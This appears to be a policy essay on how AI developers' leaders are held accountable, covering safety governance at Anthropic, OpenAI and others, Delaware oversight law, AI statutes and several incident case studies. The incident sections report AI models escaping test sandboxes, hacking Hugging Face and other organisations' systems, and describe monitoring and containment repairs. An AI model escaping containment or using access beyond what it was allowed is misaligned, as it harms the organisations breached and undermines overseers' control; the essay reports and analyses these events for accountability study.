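In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, would take over the post from Sam McCandlish, a fellow co-founder. Each co-founder owns about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A co-founder can probably defy the chief executive more easily than an ordinary employee could. But an executive's judgement ought to be compared with that of a prudent person who has no stake in the race, and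 a co-founder is far from being such a person.

The policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. In the notes to one revision, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit. The new version extended the limit to six months. Anthropic said that the extra days had improved the tests and that the risk was minimal. This is plausible, and few companies would admit to such a small lapse. Still, it responded to the missed deadline partly by extending it. The hypothetical chief executive who cut safety testing from six weeks to two did something similar, but she could amend her policy alone. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board must approve them after consulting the Trust.

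Anthropic made a larger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise that Anthropic will follow the industry-wide recommendations if its rivals do not. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but describes the goals as "not hard commitments".

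Anthropic's chief executive and the officer cannot approve a Risk Report by themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals already create similar dangers. The board and the Trust must approve it too. So Anthropic still sometimes accepts the excuse that somebody else would have done it, but more senior people have to examine it first. The rule's effect depends on who decides how heavily a report relies on this argument, and that will usually be the people who wrote the report.

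On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is good evidence that a developer's leaders can stop releases while competitors carry on, but it doesn't show that the safety officer or the Trust could stop a release that Amodei wanted. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong, and so far Anthropic has mainly shown that it is willing.

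### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust has five seats for people with no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before a planned sale of shares to the public, states that the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees choose new trustees themselves, and Anthropic announced that they had appointed Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve.

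*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. This structure suits a mission as broad as benefiting humanity, but it leaves no ordinary beneficiary to complain if the trustees do too little.

The Trust has little direct power over a release. According to the securities filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They receive advance notice of some important board decisions, and since April 2026 they have been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and reject Anthropic's choice of reviewers. To stop a release for any reason other than its reliance on rivals' risks, they would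 have to persuade or replace the directors, which could take longer than the release itself.

A vacancy can also leave the Trust without a majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the board had seven seats in October 2026. The Trust filled four of them, but one of those four was empty. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, including Amodei. The chief executive breaks ties, so Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the board had split along those lines over a release.

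The Trust is not mainly a group of AI safety specialists, although Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants. The four trustees named in October came from global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds can judge whether executives are being evasive, but they need someone else to tell them whether a test was any good.

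The hardest question is who can overrule the Trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained earlier that shareholders apparently could, but that the details were unclear. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. The founders will jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters. The trust agreement is still not public.

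Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, considers such an override a strength. According to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Fried argued in a paper with Idan Reiter that guardians of a company's mission behave more sensibly if investors can remove them. That view is reasonable for an investor, but if the Trust is meant to check executives, an override that depends on the founders is a weakness, because the founders include the chief executive and the president.

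### OpenAI's committee and its head of preparedness

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company and appoints all its directors, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety decisions. Under OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. At Anthropic, nobody outside management has such direct power to halt a release.

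The committee's independence is more doubtful. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was to sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's. However, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Fried says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, selected that board. Directors on both boards would be vetoing a release that they also had a duty to oversee for the company.

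Below the committee, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gives the final decision on a release to the chief executive or someone he designates. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations. The head of preparedness, who sits within the company's Safety Systems team, leads work on measuring dangerous capabilities and designing safeguards but has no veto under the framework. OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025 and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic a few weeks later. After a disaster, the head of preparedness would be easy to blame but could truthfully say that someone else approved the release.

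A formal power may also fail when someone uses it. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the board reversed its decision, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats. Fried and Reiter compare this with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, whose independent directors refused to renew the licence of its Israeli partner. The parent company, Unilever, overrode them and gave the partner permanent rights, so these directors, like OpenAI's, ended up further from their goal.

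Two cases are a small sample, and dismissing a chief executive is one of the most drastic things a board can do. Delaying one model for a month would probably meet less resistance, just as a regulator can fine a nursing home more easily than close it. The Safety and Security Committee's veto is therefore more useful than the old board's power of dismissal, provided its members are willing to use it against colleagues.

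### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three developers disclosed less about individuals in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind assigns decisions to internal councils, including the AGI Safety Council under co-founder Shane Legg. One of these bodies has to accept the safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable, before a model with certain dangerous capabilities becomes generally available. Meta refers to "a leadership team" that can approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. xAI, the developer of Grok, planned to give each major area of risk an "owner", but its framework did not name the owners. The company has since become part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company.

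| Company | Post or body | Who appoints and removes | Can it stop a release? | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified in the policy | Shares the decision with the chief executive | Not specified, but informs the board and the Trust |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees choose new trustees | Directly only when the case relies heavily on rivals' risks | Nobody in management |
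| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Yes | The Foundation's board |
| OpenAI | Head of preparedness | Management | No, the post is advisory | Management, within Safety Systems |
| Google DeepMind | Safety and responsibility councils | Not specified in the framework | Yes, by rejecting the safety case | Not specified in the framework |
| Meta | Leadership team | Not specified in the framework | Yes | Not specified in the framework |
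| xAI | Risk owners | Not specified in the framework | Not specified in the framework | Not specified in the framework |

Most of these posts are too weak by aviation's standard. An airline's accountable manager must control the money and have the final say on operations. At each of the five companies, only the chief executive, or Musk at xAI, clearly fits that description. A safety officer can usefully share that person's responsibility but should not take it over.

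### The oversight duty in Delaware law

Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated in Delaware, where courts have spent the past 30 years developing a duty of oversight. Directors and officers must try to set up a system for monitoring serious risks, and must respond to the information it provides. The duty comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over alleged illegal payments to doctors. The judge, William Allen, approved a settlement but called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

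The plaintiff is normally a shareholder who sues on the company's behalf. The shareholder has to do the following:

1. Show that there is no point in asking the board to bring the case, usually because at least half of the directors face a serious risk of liability or are not independent of someone who does.
2. Show either that the directors made no real effort to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings.
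3. Show bad faith, meaning that they knew they were failing to do their job.
4. Support all this with specific facts before getting the power to question witnesses.

Most claims fail at the second or third step. Almost every large company has a compliance department and a committee that receives reports, so directors can usually show that they made some effort. Even gross negligence is not bad faith. Delaware judges are also much more willing to fault a board for ignoring the law than for misjudging a business risk. But the business judgment rule does not protect directors who knowingly neglect their duty.

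Two later cases made the duty more demanding where people's lives are at stake. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), decided by the Delaware Supreme Court, concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety, and no rule requiring managers to pass such reports on. The company argued that it had followed food safety regulations and that inspectors visited its factories. The court let the case proceed because compliance and inspections did not show that the board itself had tried to monitor food safety, the most important risk for an ice cream company.

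In 2021 a lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing's directors. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that employees' safety complaints had no way to reach the directors. They also alleged that the directors treated the first 737 MAX crash mainly as a public relations problem. The judge found the allegations sufficient under both halves of the test for the case to proceed. The case settled for $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety.

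In 2023, the judge in the *McDonald's* case ruled that corporate officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. He argued that only directors had this duty, but the judge reasoned that officers are closer to the problems. An officer's duty usually covers only his or her own department, while a chief executive's covers the whole company. Officers must also report serious warnings upward. A few weeks after ruling on Fairhurst, the judge dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded once they knew of the problem.

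These cases are more promising for just culture than their low success rate suggests. The courts examine whether leaders set up ways to hear bad news. Executives control this, and reviewers can judge it partly from documents written before the accident. An executive who punishes objections and then pleads ignorance rightly does badly under this test.

But the remedy does little to repair the harm, because any money goes to the company. The $237.5 million went to Boeing, not to the families of the people who died. Insurers paid it, so the directors lost little beyond their reputations. The evidence is also getting harder to obtain, because shareholders build these cases mostly from board minutes, and in 2025 Delaware narrowed the records that a company usually has to hand over.

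The invented chief executive would probably avoid liability too. Her board heard a summary before the launch, so it had some kind of reporting system, and the head of safety's warning may never have reached the board. She heard the warning and responded by adding monitoring after the launch. That may have been careless, but a shareholder would struggle to prove that she knew she was neglecting her duty.

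### Benefit corporations and liability waivers

A Delaware company can waive its directors' liability for damages over carelessness, and most large companies do. Since 2022 it has also been able to waive some of its senior officers' liability, though not for claims brought on the company's behalf. Neither waiver covers bad faith, so shareholders can still bring oversight claims. But the waivers are one reason shareholders try to prove bad faith when the evidence might only support negligence.

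Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, which changes what their directors must consider. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. The public cannot enforce this duty. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Unless the company's charter says otherwise, directors without a conflict of interest do not act in bad faith merely by getting the balance wrong, so the usual waiver protects them.

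Public benefit status mostly permits directors to put safety ahead of profit. If Anthropic's board delays a profitable model for safety reasons, a shareholder who sues over the lost revenue has a poor case. But users injured by a model released too early have no claim under the statute. The status may help an oversight claim. Blue Bell could at least try to argue that inspectors took care of food safety, but a company whose charter makes responsible AI its purpose can hardly argue that AI safety is a side issue.

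Anthropic's new shareholders would have few alternatives to suing. As Lichtenberg notes, the filing warns that holders of the shares on sale will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote. Delaware law does not cover every developer. SpaceX is a Texas company, and since 2025 Texas has let many companies require shareholders to own up to 3 per cent of the shares before they can sue on the company's behalf. Very few people own that much of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

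### What AI laws require inside a company

GovAI notes that the main AI safety laws built on developers' own frameworks. This helps explain why two of the laws require developers to describe their internal governance but largely let them design it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the internal governance practices they use to ensure that staff follow it. They must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework.

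The quarterly report is the most valuable part for holding leaders to account. With it, a director can't as easily claim that nobody told her, and shareholders have a record of warnings if they later bring an oversight claim. SB 53 also creates legal duties, which brings AI safety closer to the kind of compliance that Delaware judges expect boards to monitor.

But SB 53 would do little about the hypothetical release. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a chief executive can still amend the rule before a release that would have broken it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also covers only a few dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control. Even these count only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of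 damage. The definition would not cover bad medical advice given to hundreds of separate users.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. A dedicated state office will oversee developers, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

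The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is much more specific about people. It divides responsibility for the most serious risks among four functions:

| Function | Who might hold it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee |
| Ownership | Executives who run the research and products that create the risk |
| Support and monitoring | A senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run those activities |
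| Assurance | An internal audit chief or similar, with help from outside assessors |

The third function is the most important, because the person checking the risks should not also be in charge of creating them. A chief science officer could not properly fill it alone. Companies must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, which partly addresses the worry about scapegoats. The code recommends pay incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and surveys on whether staff feel able to raise concerns.

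Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance in some other way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

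Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the company earns California's maximum fine for one violation in about eight minutes, whereas a fine of three per cent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. Both fines fall on the company, and neither law makes a named executive lose anything.

None of the main AI proposals in the US Congress in 2026 has become law. In December, "The strongest AI bills yet", in the newsletter Transformer, described three that would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. The three are Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable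 for some of the harm their models do to third parties. These measures would mainly give an outsider the power to block a model, a check that a safety officer's employer cannot guarantee. They target companies more than individual executives.

Developers are also trying to influence the result. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was unsure it was better than passing nothing. A federal law that removed California's quarterly reports to directors without replacing them could make leaders less accountable even while making their companies more accountable.

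### The five conditions on paper

Accountability for repairing harm binds a leader only if a named person must make a specific repair by a deadline, there is a public record, an outsider checks the work, failure has a consequence the leader cannot waive, and the people harmed have a say. The developers' documents are mostly about preventing harm rather than repairing it, but the same conditions can be used to judge a promise to prevent harm.

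Anthropic meets the first condition in part. It has a named post with written duties, and that officer and the chief executive decide on releases. But the roadmap's goals belong to the company as a whole, and Anthropic can revise them. OpenAI clearly assigns the final decision to the chief executive or his delegate, but its framework does not make either of them personally responsible for fixing a particular fault. Meta's "leadership team" and xAI's unnamed owners do not meet the condition.

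Anthropic does best on the second condition. It has to publish Risk Reports at least every six months, admit missed goals and explain changes to its safeguards. California's law creates some public record for all the large developers by requiring them to publish their frameworks and a report with each new frontier model.

Companies keep a good deal of control over the outside checks on them. Anthropic commissions a yearly review of whether it followed its procedures, but the review does not cover whether its decisions were right. A full outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their criticisms, but they get the report when the board does, after the chief executive and the officer have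 approved it. OpenAI's committee can act before a release, but most of its members are likely to be directors of the company they are checking.

No developer clearly meets the fourth condition. None of the frameworks makes an executive forfeit pay or lose her job for missing a safety commitment. A board could impose either penalty but doesn't have to. The most reliable consequence is a fine on the company, which in California is very small. Suppose a rushed release would add $5 million to an executive's bonus and expose her company to a $1 million fine. Even if the fine is certain, she gains by going ahead, because the company pays it.

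The fifth condition is missing altogether. Anthropic's trustees are supposed to consider humanity's interests, and OpenAI's Foundation has a similar mission, but neither has to include or consult anyone the company's models have hurt. A bereaved family can write to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, but unlike employees, they have no right under the policy to have their complaint investigated.

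## What leaders have answered for after AI incidents

The consequences leaders have faced after AI incidents seem to have depended more on how honest their companies were with regulators than on how the leaders managed safety. The two best-documented cases involve self-driving cars.

### Uber's fatal test drive

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reported in 2019 that she had been looking at her phone. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside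 marked crossings.

The NTSB gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras recorded whether drivers were watching the road, but managers rarely checked the footage. Uber had also done little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

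An Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging the company in 2019. The following year, another prosecutor charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone." *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. The operator, as the nearest human, protects the technology and its makers by taking the blame for a system the operator only partly controlled. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both concentrated on the operators, although much of the control had passed to automatic equipment and its designers.

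Vasquez bore some responsibility. Uber banned drivers from using phones, so her conduct would probably count as a possible reckless violation under Reason's culpability decision tree. But a reviewer who starts with her act is less likely to examine the decision to remove the second crew member. Reviewers examining the executives' conduct would have asked who made that decision and what they replaced the second person with.

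Executives had also received a warning five days before the crash. Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing unit, emailed them that the cars were routinely in accidents and that some drivers seemed poorly trained, as The Information later reported. That left them little time to act, but enough to put a second person back in the cars.

Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family, stopped testing on public roads for nine months and then restored the two-person crews. The NTSB could recommend further changes but not order them. Eric Meyhofer, who ran the self-driving unit, stayed in charge until Uber agreed to sell it in December 2020. No executive appears to have faced a public penalty. The only criminal sentence went to the safety driver, who had the least power over how Uber tested its cars.

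### Cruise's incomplete account

Leaders at Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, fared much worse. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

The day after a Cruise driverless car hit and dragged a pedestrian, Cruise staff played regulators a video of the crash but did not tell them about the dragging, which more than 100 employees already knew about. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing the whole video. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that leaders had set out to deceive anyone.

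California suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars three weeks after the crash. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine senior people, including its chief operating officer and chief legal officer. It also laid off about 900 other employees, few of whom were probably involved in the disclosure. Cruise recalled its 950 cars to change how the software behaved after a collision, and reached a private settlement with the injured woman.

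Cruise paid about $2.1 million in penalties: $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency, and $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, after admitting that it had filed a false report. That was trivial compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permit did far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The threat of losing the permit was believable because San Francisco could manage without robotaxis.

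Nearly all these penalties were for what Cruise did after the crash, and nobody had to answer publicly for the earlier decisions about design and expansion. Fault in the company's response was easier to establish than whether executives had put driverless cars on the road too soon. Investigators could compare what staff knew with what they told officials, without having to decide how safe a robotaxi should be.

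The executives who left also took no further part in the repair. By May 2024 Vogt had raised $150 million for a new robotics company. His resignation did not help the injured woman or fix the software, though that is no reason to think he deserved a harsher penalty.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot" that should never have happened.

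In late May, a team at OpenAI saw models reach the internet without permission. When related activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not understand the significance of what that team had seen. The tests resumed after some repairs. OpenAI monitored much of its training by reading its models' reasoning, but it did not monitor these tests that way. It now thinks its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

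OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", it should have responded sooner to some early signals. The qualification is partly fair, because models had not done anything quite like this before. But a reviewer doesn't need hindsight to ask why the observation in May had not reached the people in charge by July, or why the monitoring left out tests in which powerful models ran with reduced safeguards. Executives, more than the engineers on duty, should answer these questions.

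OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out the promised repairs:

- Stricter isolation for research systems.
- Monitoring of models' reasoning across frontier training and testing.
- Rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and which teams must respond.
- Clearer authority to pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

Under one new rule, which is easy to check, responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Most of the other promises have no deadline. The company says it will decide which teams own each part of a response, but it has not named anyone who missed a warning or who must complete a repair. Its internal Safety Advisory Group and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversee the work.

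OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the models it planned to release next, and kept its largest planned run on hold. These pauses were expensive, so they are better evidence of seriousness than a promise to improve. But they were voluntary, and OpenAI could end them when it chose.

By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken too long to reveal that an agent had entered a government health statistics portal in June. He made the breach public after a phone call with Altman (Ortutay, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, 2026). Altman said publicly that the company was conducting an extensive review, and OpenAI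 again paused training of its most advanced models. He has therefore answered for the incidents by explaining them, but no sanction on him or any other executive has become public.

### Anthropic and the outside tester

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents in which Claude models had reached outside organisations' real systems. The models were meant to be offline, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left them with internet access.

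Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped its hacking tests the same day and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything, so Anthropic might have been able to keep quiet. A just culture is supposed to encourage this kind of report. However, the earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic looked only after a competitor had made its own disclosure.

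Anthropic wrote that, "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture", it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. A blameless postmortem looks for causes without punishing anyone. Software engineers developed the practice partly from Dekker's ideas. This approach suits the engineer who misread how a partner had set up a machine. It also keeps Irregular from becoming a crumple zone that absorbs the blame, which was a real possibility because Google and Meta disclosed breaches during tests that Irregular ran.

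But "ours alone" refers to a company of several thousand people, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows why the executives' role should be examined separately. In April, well before the disclosures, the company began a large effort to strengthen its security and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, and that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence there. Whoever set those priorities may have been reasonable given the other dangers at the time, and the scale of the effort suggests that leaders were taking security seriously, but a blameless review of a misconfigured machine will not settle whether the priorities were right.

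The repairs include software that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment, explicit limits in the model's instructions, and practices that outside testers must accept before they get models with reduced safeguards. A later search of 481 million transcripts found a total of four incidents, all in tests built by one partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. Anthropic has not publicly named an executive responsible for these repairs either, though its Responsible Scaling Officer would be an obvious candidate.

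### Who checked the companies

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the breach. They published 91 pages, but OpenAI had limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. They could examine what the models did that week, but the observation in May and the decision to resume testing fell outside it, so OpenAI itself examined what its managers had missed. OpenAI did publish unflattering findings about the earlier period, but an investigator without that limit could also have asked which executives knew.

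Outside testers have since found gaps in how OpenAI monitors its own agents, and the company has widened that monitoring. Anthropic said in July it was discussing a METR review with access to all its transcripts, which would be broader in scope.

Only a government can check a company that doesn't want to be checked. The European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month or in January.

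It is uncertain whether the EU's AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both sets of breaches happened during testing. The Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal work, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers that work. The companies would pay any fines. If the Commission investigates, it would be sensible to treat prompt disclosure more leniently than delay. Google confirmed that its model had hacked three companies in May only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Punishing Anthropic more heavily than Google would discourage developers from searching their records.

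American lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach also target organisations. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI and its Foundation in September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the suit relies on a California law, in force since January, that bars a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The law stops a company from shifting blame to its own model, but it doesn't help anyone decide which person inside the company was responsible. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

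California filed its own suit in November. OpenAI responded that the state appeared to be singling it out, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026 news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

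The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to study the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He thinks OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

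Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the three shared or which rule they broke. Both accounts could be partly true. A company needs to keep some information secret, particularly security flaws that others could exploit, and someone who works on safety can mishandle it. Someone can also break a confidentiality rule that nobody enforced until the disclosures became embarrassing.

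The uncertainty matters more than the verdict to colleagues deciding whether to speak. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes the letter's warning that the company's statements had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". The people making that claim are in a dispute with their employer, and nobody has published figures on whether staff now report less. But the claim fits what happened after the Schiphol prosecution.

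The three addressed their letter to bodies that included the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee. Those bodies are supposed to hear bad news that managers might prefer to withhold, but this news came from people who had already lost their jobs. James Reason wanted the people who collect reports to be separate from those who can punish. OpenAI could move closer to this by requiring the committee to review any dismissal of safety staff before it takes effect, and by publishing what employees may tell evaluators the company invites in.

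California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report concerns about catastrophic risks to state or federal authorities, or to people with authority inside the company. It does not list private evaluators such as METR, so a researcher who speaks frankly to one has to rely on the employer's own rules for protection.

Outsiders have helped expose some AI safety incidents. A newspaper's questions led to Google's admission, and the research lab Transluce traced several hacking attempts to agents that appeared to come from OpenAI. Nolan (2026) therefore slightly overstates AI companies' control in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* by arguing that they alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. But outsiders can usually see only what a model did to other people's systems, and they depend on employees to learn what executives knew.

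### Executives as defendants

Families whose relatives died after using chatbots have sued executives by name. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued over the death of her teenage son, who had formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. The defendants included Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. A federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the founders were personally liable.

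The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, and several other families have named Altman as a defendant. The claims against Altman remain allegations, and no court appears to have found him or any other AI executive personally liable for a user's death.

Under California law, executives can be liable for harm they personally directed or took part in, but not merely for holding their post. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a woman had put up outdoor lights after a burglary at her home, and the directors of her housing association ordered her to disconnect them. An intruder attacked her the night she disconnected them. The California Supreme Court held that the directors could be personally liable if they knew of the danger and unreasonably failed to deal with it.

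This explains why the families allege that Altman himself moved up the launch of GPT-4o and overruled his safety team. If they can prove it, the case would be about a particular person's decision to weaken a safeguard, much like the order about the lights. They would still have to show that more testing would probably have prevented the deaths, which is harder than showing that a light would have deterred an intruder.

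A lawsuit can force an executive to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. None of the companies' own reviews has done this in public. A settlement usually ends the process before the public learns much, and the company or its insurer would normally pay it.

### Scoring the cases

None of the four companies' responses meets all five conditions for holding a leader accountable for making a repair. The scores below are based on what was public by early December 2026.

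| Condition | Uber | Cruise | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named person owes a specified repair | No | No, the company owed it | No, only teams and functions | No |
| Deadline and public record | Partly, through the NTSB's recommendations | Mostly, through orders with reporting duties | Partly, with detailed reports but few dates | Partly, with detailed reports but few dates |
| Outside check | Partly, but the NTSB could not compel changes | Yes, by regulators and prosecutors | Partly, and the main review covered one week | Partly, with a METR review planned |
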